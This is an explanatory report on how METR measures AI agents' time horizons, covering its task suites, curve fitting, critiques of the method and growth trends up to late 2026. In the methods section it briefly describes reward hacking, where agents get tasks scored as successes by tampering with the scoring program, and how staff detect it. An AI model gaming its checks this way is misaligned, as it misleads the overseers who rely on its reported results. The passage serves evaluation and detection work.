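# Long tasks and AI agents: how time horizons grow, how tasks are chained into larger work, and what this means for AI research

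## Task length, AI agents and the basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It takes a step with a tool, such as running a program or editing a file, reads the result and decides the next step. An agent can therefore change files itself, whereas a chatbot returns text that a person must then put to use. How much an agent can take on is usually measured by task length, the time a skilled person would need for the same work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same set of mostly software tasks. GPT-2, a model from 2019, succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a person two seconds, while o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, did so at tasks that take a person 110 minutes.

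### A bug fix, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix the failing tests for a website's login code. (Tests are small programs that check whether other code does what it should.) Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, follows almost exactly this job through four passes of the loop in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. On the first pass, the model requests to run the tests, and three of them fail. On the second, it requests to read two files, the login code and the tests. On the third, it edits the login code and runs the tests again, and all three succeed. On the fourth, it writes one sentence reporting the fix and requests nothing more, so the loop ends.

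A language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs another program to act on a computer. To run tests, for example, the model writes a short request in an agreed format, naming a tool and what to do with it. An ordinary program called the scaffold reads the request, runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model, which then writes its next request. The scaffold runs this loop, gives the model its tools and manages its memory. AI companies often call it a "harness". In Anthropic's usage, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Tools are the actions the scaffold offers. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code's tools include searching and editing files, running commands and searching the web, and without tools the model could only reply with text.

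OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that each reply from the model is either a request for a tool or a message to the user, and that the scaffold continues the loop until the model sends a message instead of a request. This rule doesn't check that the bug is gone. In the login example, the second run of the tests checked that, and it happened only because the model requested it. People can also stop the loop from outside by capping the number of passes or the spending. A cap of two passes would have ended the login job before the edit.

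The loop matters because the model had to see which tests failed and read the code before it could work out what to change. Answering a simple question about which files are in a folder may take two or three passes. Reorganising the login code and updating its tests can take dozens of tool calls, each depending on the results of earlier ones.

Codex sends the model the conversation history with every call, and the history grows with every file and every page of test output. It has to fit in the model's context window, which Bolin defines as the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model can use in one call, counting both input and output. Fixing three tests will not come near this limit, but a job with hundreds of tool calls may reach it. Before that happens, the scaffold usually compacts the history by replacing the older part with a summary, and the work continues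 from there. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in compaction, and advises people to keep standing rules in a separate file, which the scaffold sends again with every request.

The model supplies the decisions and the scaffold supplies nearly everything else, so a test result measures the two together. Kwa and colleagues therefore define an agent as a model together with its scaffold. A good scaffold cannot make up for a weak model, though. GPT-2 fails completely in the loop that researchers use for recent models, so they had to test it with a simpler method.

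### Length in human time

Most of the standard measurements of task length, including those of Kwa and colleagues, come from METR (pronounced "meter"), which stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced agents to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its funding comes mainly from donations and none of it from AI companies, but it relies on them for large amounts of free model access. It has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

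Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts models from different years on one scale. This is hard to do with the usual tool, a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks on which one counts successes. David Rein, a METR researcher and one of Kwa's co-authors, described the problem to Filan (2026) in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The tasks in any one benchmark tend to be about equally hard. Models start near the bottom and reach the top within a few years, and then somebody builds a harder benchmark. Comparing models from 2017 and 2025 therefore means comparing results from two different tests by feel.

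The tasks that Kwa and colleagues used take people from seconds to many hours. Picking the shell script (a small file of commands) out of four file names takes a person 3 seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. Writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, with a target of thirty times the original speed, takes 8 hours.

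Another reason to test agents on increasingly long tasks is that this should reveal a weakness that increasingly difficult questions will miss. Rein pointed out that models could already answer mathematical olympiad questions that very few people can solve, yet they often failed at jobs only slightly harder than booking a flight. The explanation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) is that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step.

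Filan objected that two tasks can take the same time but differ in difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes for people who know how, and so, perhaps, does solving a simple differential equation for people who know how, but the equation is surely harder in some sense. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. If the person being timed already has the right background, the time they take should track something like the number of actions the task requires, which is closer to what an agent has to be good at. He called counting actions "mushy" and conceded that some METR tasks depend more on expertise than on long sequences of actions. One of them asks for an attack on a modified version of an old cryptographic algorithm, where much of the difficulty lies in knowing which published attack to adapt.

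A task's length also depends on who does it. METR's timed attempts, or human baselines, come from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They know their field but have never seen the particular project. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An hour on METR's scale could therefore be about 3 to 12 minutes for someone who already knows the code. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of running measurements, suggests thinking of the person being timed as a new hire or a freelancer.

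METR uses these times to calculate a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a curve fitted to the model's successes and failures gives it an even chance of success. Task length here is the time a person needs, though people often misread it as the time the agent runs. On tasks they complete, METR reports, agents are "typically several times faster" than people, in large part because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go where a person would write, try and rewrite, and they have less to look up. They also produce code faster. METR publishes no exact running times, since these vary too much with the agent's setup and with the company whose machines run the model. An agent working at five times human speed, for example, would finish a 10-hour task in two hours.

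Conversely, a claim that an agent "worked for 30 hours" gives its running time but doesn't establish its time horizon. A loop can run for a long time on a vague request such as "improve this codebase", and those hours are not evidence that it could finish a hard 10-hour task.

A 10-hour horizon also doesn't mean that one can safely hand over any shorter task. METR (2026), a note by a main author of the original study, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate, which is a poor basis for delegation. Where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, the note puts the success rate needed to make automation worthwhile at 98% or more.

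### What counts as one task

METR's rule is that a task must be a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. A file of a thousand one-hour maths problems is therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a 1,000-hour task. Searching ten million words for a few scattered facts doesn't count as one long task either. A manager could divide either job among a hundred people, or a scaffold could divide it among a hundred copies of a model, and no person or copy would need the others' results.

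METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, and those problems make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The login bug would become this kind of task if the repair made the three tests pass but broke the password reset, and fixing the reset then exposed an older fault in the database. A hundred people could not do that work in a hundredth of the time, because nobody can start on the database fault until the earlier repairs have exposed it. This kind of work also strains an agent's context window, because the agent has to keep the history of the job, or at least a good summary of it, whereas it can start each maths problem with an empty window.

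So an agent with a short horizon can complete a very large amount of work if that work can be split into short tasks. Much real work can be partly split this way. Engineers routinely divide large projects into tasks whose results feed one another, and agents can do these tasks in order or in parallel, which is known as chaining. METR's rule is clear at the two extremes but less clear in between, and it gets harder to apply as tasks get longer. METR observes that most projects that take people months involve other people, while every task in its own suite is self-contained and involves no back-and-forth with a human. According to the note, these tasks therefore can't be used to determine whether a model with a three-year horizon would match a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone for three years.

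### Tests, real work and the pace of research

"Agents can do 10-hour tasks", "agents do 10-hour tasks at work" and "AI research is speeding up" are separate claims that require separate evidence.

Agents' performance on tests is the best measured of the three. Test tasks have clear instructions and are checkable, meaning that a program can score the result automatically. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extend METR's measurements of public models to November 2026, and they add in their title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

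In real work, agents do jobs that nobody designed as tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks from the company's own research. On tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

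Measuring how all this affects the pace of AI research means looking at whole laboratories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this for one company. METR had unusual access to internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast this year as in previous years, and researchers estimate that greater use of AI in research and development could account for about 80% of the speed-up. These studies respond to concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more.

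An AI agent's time horizon cannot be simply converted into a research speed-up. METR argues that this would require knowing how long people spend writing instructions for the agent, waiting for it, checking its output and doing parts of the job by hand. Even complete data on this would cover only labour, while AI research also needs computing power and data. Rein told Filan that these might hold progress back even if the supply of research talent grew by several orders of magnitude.

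## How a time horizon is measured

A time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on which tasks METR chose, which people it timed and what shape of curve it fitted to the agent's results. Changing any of these can shift one model's horizon a lot, but it usually affects the estimated growth rate much less.

### The tasks

METR draws its tasks from three collections. HCAST is the largest, with software tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench has a few research engineering problems in machine learning, which METR rates at eight hours each. SWAA (short for "software atomic actions") consists of single steps from a programmer's work, each 1 to 30 seconds long. Kwa and colleagues wrote these to measure models from before 2023. The current suite has 157 HCAST tasks, 5 RE-Bench tasks and all 66 SWAA tasks.

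A ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, such as setting up a common open-source package. Tasks that could be worth paying for on their own first appear at about an hour.

A program scores every task. Some tasks are scored as pass or fail. Others get a numerical score, and the agent succeeds if it reaches a threshold that METR sets to represent human performance. For a RE-Bench task, the threshold is the average score that people reached after seven to nine hours. An agent that succeeds at one of these tasks has therefore matched a typical expert's day of work on an open-ended problem, rather than finished a job with a definite end.

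The suite has about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the rest. METR therefore weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### Timing people

METR pays people to attempt the tasks, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the short SWAA tasks, but only 286 of 558 at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

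METR estimates task lengths only from successful human attempts, because people often failed for reasons it considered irrelevant. It combines the successful times with a geometric mean, multiplying the times together and taking the square root for two people, the cube root for three, and so on. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean is less affected by a single very slow attempt. METR estimates that ordinary averages would make the task lengths about 25% longer.

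When no human has completed a task, either because everyone failed or because nobody tried, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes after consulting an expert. The original study did this for 21 tasks. The share of tasks with estimated lengths has since grown, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts it at 29% of the current suite.

Task lengths are rough whether they come from attempts at the task or from researchers' estimates. In a note on modelling choices, Alexander Barry compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and found that about 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length (METR, 2026). For researchers' estimates, the same share falls within a factor of four. A task that METR estimates at four hours could well take two hours or eight, and occasionally the estimate will be further off.

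### Running the agent

METR's staff first use a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold for the new model and fix failures caused by the setup. They then run the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger test set (the original study used eight runs), up to a limit on time and tokens. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but in practice the whole process takes at least a week or two because machines break down and some tasks need repair.

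The staff then check for reward hacking, where an agent gets a task scored as a success without doing what was asked, for instance by tampering with the scoring program. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several reviewers read the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary, so the final success rates depend partly on human judgement about what counts as cheating. The staff also check whether the model had enough tokens to finish.

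### From results to a curve

METR now has a length for each task and a success rate for each agent on it. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^b)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task length and T50 is the 50% time horizon. When t equals T50, the fraction inside the brackets is 1 and p is one half, whatever the value of b. The number b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of T50 and b are the ones that make the agent's actual successes and failures most probable.

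The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a task of length t, the odds are (T50/t)^b. Suppose T50 is 12 hours and b is 2/3. A task of 1.5 hours is one eighth as long as T50, so the odds of success are 8^(2/3), or 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance. A task of 96 hours is eight times as long as T50, so the odds are 1 to 4, or 20%. Task length therefore has to rise 64-fold for the chance of success to drop from 80% to 20%. With a steeper curve, say b = 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours instead of 1.5, and the 50% horizon would still be 12.

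These numbers are close to METR's March 2026 estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of just over an hour.

The curve is unreliable at both ends. None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the 20% figure at 96 hours in the example is an extrapolation. At the short end, the same formula gives a 99% horizon of about 44 seconds, but METR does not publish 99% horizons. According to METR, measuring them properly would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, and almost none of the tasks could be faulty. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

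A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on any one task can be far from 50%. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives an agent the same kind of job every week may therefore see it succeed nearly always or almost never.

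### How wide the error bars are

METR estimates the uncertainty in a time horizon by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random from its suite, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It redraws the tasks within each family and the runs within each task in the same way, then fits the curve again and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the confidence interval. This interval shows how much the estimate could have changed if METR had picked other, similar tasks.

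The intervals have usually spanned about a factor of two in each direction, and they widen when a model succeeds at most of the suite, because it fails so few tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote about results like this, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. For the November 2026 measurements, Kinniment and colleagues used newer and harder tasks.

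Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than estimates of a single model's horizon. If the suite contains unusually hard two-hour tasks, every model's horizon comes out too low, but the ratio between two models' horizons changes less than either horizon does. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon.

### The revisions of early 2026

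In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK's AI Security Institute, but this made little difference. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with Inspect.

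The new tasks mattered more. METR recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and older models mostly moved down while newer ones moved up:

| Model | Original suite (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
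| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Nearly all the new figures lie inside the old confidence intervals, but together they make growth since 2023 look faster. METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

The larger suite narrowed the error bars. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of 14 in the old suite. The resampling treats every task length as exact, so adding long tasks with estimated lengths narrows the interval even though those lengths remain uncertain.

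On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its code included regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fit. The penalty applied to large values of b, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data constrain its curve mainly at those shorter lengths, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

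A few failures on very easy tasks can distort the result in the same way. The logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a one-minute task, so when the model does fail one, the fit flattens the whole curve. In METR's note, Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered record was strictly better. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, instead estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high, because tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty.

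Barry also checked which curves best predicted results on task families he left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same b for every model did best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this, then improved on it by dropping the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In their fit, 30-minute tasks are hardly harder for AI systems than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty rises at a fairly even rate elsewhere. If this is right, going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain.

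### Artificial tasks

The statistical work largely accepts METR's tasks and its figures for how long they take humans. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes both and concludes that it is hard to say what, if anything, of substance the measurements show.

Witkin's objection to the tasks starts from METR's own list of how they differ from real work. Programs score all the tasks, which rules out work that needs a value judgement. No task involves other agents, few involve scarce resources, and a single mistake is rarely fatal. The environment changes little unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues had turned such differences into 16 "messiness" factors and scored every task of a minute or longer on them. No model they tested succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

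METR concedes much of this. Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length. But success rates rose at a similar pace in the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau in the messier half. The 30% ceiling also applies to models released up to early 2025. Witkin's argument is stronger on what a horizon means in a workplace than on whether the trend is real.

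METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond METR's own tasks. It found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and programming, all growing quickly, while horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were about 50 times shorter. Witkin replied, in a comment published by Transformer, that these benchmarks share the faults of METR's: many of their task times are annotators' guesses, their tasks are no more realistic, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. If so, the agreement between the benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems.

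The point about training also applies to METR's own suite. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original suite had only 14 tasks at the lengths that mattered most for models at the time, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning. AI companies were deliberately improving their models in these areas, and one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. METR acknowledges this problem. Any task that a program can score can also be used for training, so test tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities at all would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks.

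Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. About a third of the HCAST task families that Witkin could identify in the original suite had public solutions. METR counts 34 public tasks among the 228 in its current suite. When it left them out, most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5 to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed its high scores on the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the model also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain the drop, but a few tasks can still change a model's estimated horizon a lot.

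### A small and biased sample of people

Witkin considers the human completion times a worse problem than the tasks. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original study had about three successful attempts per HCAST task, often by the same people. Witkin calls it unscientific to generalise from such a group to all software engineers. METR also paid $50 to $100 an hour, so people earned more if they worked more slowly.

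The pay scheme also included bonuses for success and speed, which reduced the incentive to work slowly. By Witkin's own account, someone paid $100 an hour for a task that takes four hours on average would get $200 for succeeding and another $400 for being the fastest. Taking an extra hour would earn them $100. Only someone with little chance of being the fastest would gain from working slowly, though on a hard task that may be most people.

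METR accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people in its sample, and that different conventions for measuring how long people take could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. It argues that it applied the same conventions throughout and that its longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, so errors in the human times would have to be enormous to hide or create a trend.

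*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this defence in November. METR's analysis treats each human time as exact, so the reanalysis added the uncertainty from having few attempts per task, failed attempts, and only estimated times for tasks nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. Including uncertainty in the human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be about 5 hours or about 28.

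An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number does not change the doubling time. If everyone METR timed was too slow by the same factor, the whole trend line would be too high, but it would rise just as steeply. Recruiting from one professional network would mostly cause this kind of error. Witkin's complaint about the sample is therefore a good reason to distrust a claim that a model has a 12-hour horizon, but it gives little reason to doubt that horizons have grown exponentially on these tasks.

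The growth rate would change if the error differed between short and long tasks, but measuring over many doublings limits the effect. The horizon doubled a little over 14 times between GPT-2, at 2 seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. If METR had overstated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, one of those doublings would be false, and the doubling time would lengthen by about 7%. The same error would matter far more over a short period. Lee gives o1, from December 2024, a horizon of 40 minutes, only about four doublings below Claude Opus 4.6. Removing one of them would lengthen the doubling time by nearly a third.

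This concern matters because most of the long tasks have estimated lengths. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a systematic error in those estimates could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises another possible bias, that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and actual growth would be faster than METR reports. This can't be checked with the public data, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed.

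Several known errors bias horizon estimates, some upward and some downward. Leaving out failed human attempts makes horizons too low, since a person who gives up after six hours shows that the task may take longer than six. Counting these attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Random error in the task lengths makes the strongest models' horizons too high, because the tasks with the longest listed times are likely to be ones whose lengths METR overestimated. To estimate this effect for Claude Opus 4.6, Barry added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered the 50% horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR's note stresses that the method is very uncertain.

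People failed at nearly half of their attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, so a model with a 50% success rate may be doing about as well as they did. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore defines the horizon as the longest task at which a model still succeeds more often than the people METR tested, and finds much faster growth on that measure. The comparison is weak on long tasks because people had little incentive to persist, so a model can beat someone who gave up without being able to do the task reliably.

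### Inferring task length from model performance

Timing more people would reduce these errors, but each attempt at a long task takes days of an expert's time. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how long people need for a task by looking at which models succeed at it.

BRIDGE uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together, using only the record of who answered what correctly. Questions that only the best candidates get right are rated as hard, and answering them correctly raises a candidate's estimated ability. BRIDGE treats models as the candidates and tasks as the questions. The chance that a model succeeds is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − d))), where θ is the model's ability, d is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When ability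 equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The method works even when some results are missing, which matters because the researchers had results for only 51% of the possible pairs of model and task.

Difficulty on this scale has no unit, since adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing. To give it one, Liu and colleagues used the 170 tasks in METR's original suite, for which they have both a difficulty and a human time. A straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation. Each additional point of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, so if a task takes people one hour, a task three points harder should take them about eleven and a half hours.

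The researchers then applied this line to four other benchmarks, which cover bug reports from open-source software, machine learning competitions, professional tasks from 44 occupations, and cybersecurity contests. The predictions agreed well with rough human times where these existed, as they did for the bug reports and the cybersecurity contests. The calculated horizons doubled about every six months, close to METR's original result of seven months.

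BRIDGE makes it easy to put new benchmarks on the same scale as METR's, but it cannot correct METR's human times, because it takes its unit from them. If METR's people were all twice as slow as typical professionals, BRIDGE's predictions would be twice as long as they should be. The straight line is also hard to reconcile with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so predictions in that range are doubtful. The method cannot reliably estimate a task's difficulty unless at least one model has solved it, so BRIDGE dropped every cybersecurity task that no model had solved. For tasks that no current model can solve, someone still has to time a person or make an estimate.

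## How fast time horizons have grown

In 2019 the best language models had a 50% time horizon of two seconds. By November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, more than three working days. METR used its original task suite at first, then TH1.1 from January 2026, and a harder suite, TH2, for the November update.

| Model | Release | Task suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
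|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | original | 2 s | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | original | about 30 s | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | TH1.1 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | TH1.1 | 40 min | – | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | TH1.1 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min – 3 h 21 min | 20 min (original suite) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1.1 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min – 8 h | 25 min (original suite) |
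| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min | 27 min (original suite) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | TH1.1 | 11 h 59 min | 5–66 h | just over 1 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | TH1.1 | at least 16 h | unreliable | – |
| Best public models | November 2026 | TH2 | up to 27 h | – | – |

METR calculated the TH1.1 horizons of GPT-4, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in January, before it corrected its curve fitting in March. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is the corrected one. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that METR first published about 14.5 hours. The table therefore slightly understates the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which was 2.7-fold on the uncorrected scale.

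In the about seven months of 2025 between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled, while the 80% horizon grew by a third. On the original suite, *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdo, 2025), gives o3 a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the difference in growth may come from METR's fitting mistake, because a curve that is too shallow puts the two horizons too far apart. Measured with the corrected fit and the larger suite, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon more than twice as long as its predecessor's. METR describes the 50% and 80% trends over the whole record as very similar.

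### The doubling times

METR and its readers quote at least six different growth rates. The last column of this table converts each one into growth per year.

| Period | Task suite | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | original | 196 days (about 7 months) | 162–223 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | original | 165 days | 129–211 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9-fold |
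| Since 2024 | original | 109 days | – | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | – | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | TH2 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | – | 10-fold |

The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. On the original task suite, the same method gives 196 days for a trend that starts in 2019 and 109 days for one that starts in 2024. The seven-month figure averages the slow growth of the early years with the faster growth since.

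The tasks also changed, and METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, TH1.1, partly because its scaffold would have needed significant changes. To get a trend from 2019, METR combined the old estimates for these three models with the new estimates for later ones. The combined trend has the same doubling time as before, 196 days, but METR notes that the points now fit a straight line slightly less well. One would expect this if growth had sped up partway through.

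With the new suite, the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. This change is more surprising than the old estimate's confidence interval suggests. The new figure lies inside that interval, but METR points out that the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. The original trend uses 17 models that set a record when they came out, while the TH1.1 trend uses 11, so a line that starts in 2024 rests on very few points. METR's later fit, after the March correction, hardly changed the figure for the period since 2023, which Metavert gives as 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158.

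These doubling times are easy to confuse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four months is roughly the TH1.1 figure for the period since 2023.

The 3.6-month doubling time in the November update is not enough by itself to tell whether growth sped up or slowed down during 2026, because no comparison with the earlier figures holds the tasks, the models and the period all fixed. It is about half the seven-month figure, longer than the 89 days that TH1.1 gave for the period since 2024, and nearly identical to the 109 days that the original suite gave for that period.

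### How the old suite ran out of hard tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Even the newer suite, TH1.1, had none longer than about 30 hours. Within weeks of its release, Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the suite's hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit on the model's horizon and made the confidence interval lopsided. The central estimate is 2.4 times the lower end of 5 hours, while the upper end of 66 hours is 5.5 times the central estimate.

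The upper end of METR's 95% interval can be very high when a model consistently fails only a few families of long tasks. To get the interval, METR redraws its dozens of task families many times, and each draw misses any particular family about 37% of the time. If a model fails only three families, about one draw in twenty misses all three (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). Such a draw includes almost no failures on long tasks, so the fitted curve falls to 50% only at some enormous task length. These draws determine the upper end of the interval, because it cuts off only the top 2.5% of draws. If the model failed ten such families, only about one draw in 20,000 would miss them all.

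Joel Becker of METR described the same problem to Lee. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was then about 14.5 hours, and Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to 8 or 20 hours.

In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, already in the range it calls unreliable. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that the result set off a weekend of excited argument on social media about whether AI was "taking off". The estimate could not settle that argument, because results from the old suite don't reliably separate a 16-hour horizon from one several times longer. In October, METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as models without time horizons. The lack of hard tasks may not be the only reason, since METR has too little capacity to test every model. Its public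 chart went for months without a reliable new measurement of the strongest models.

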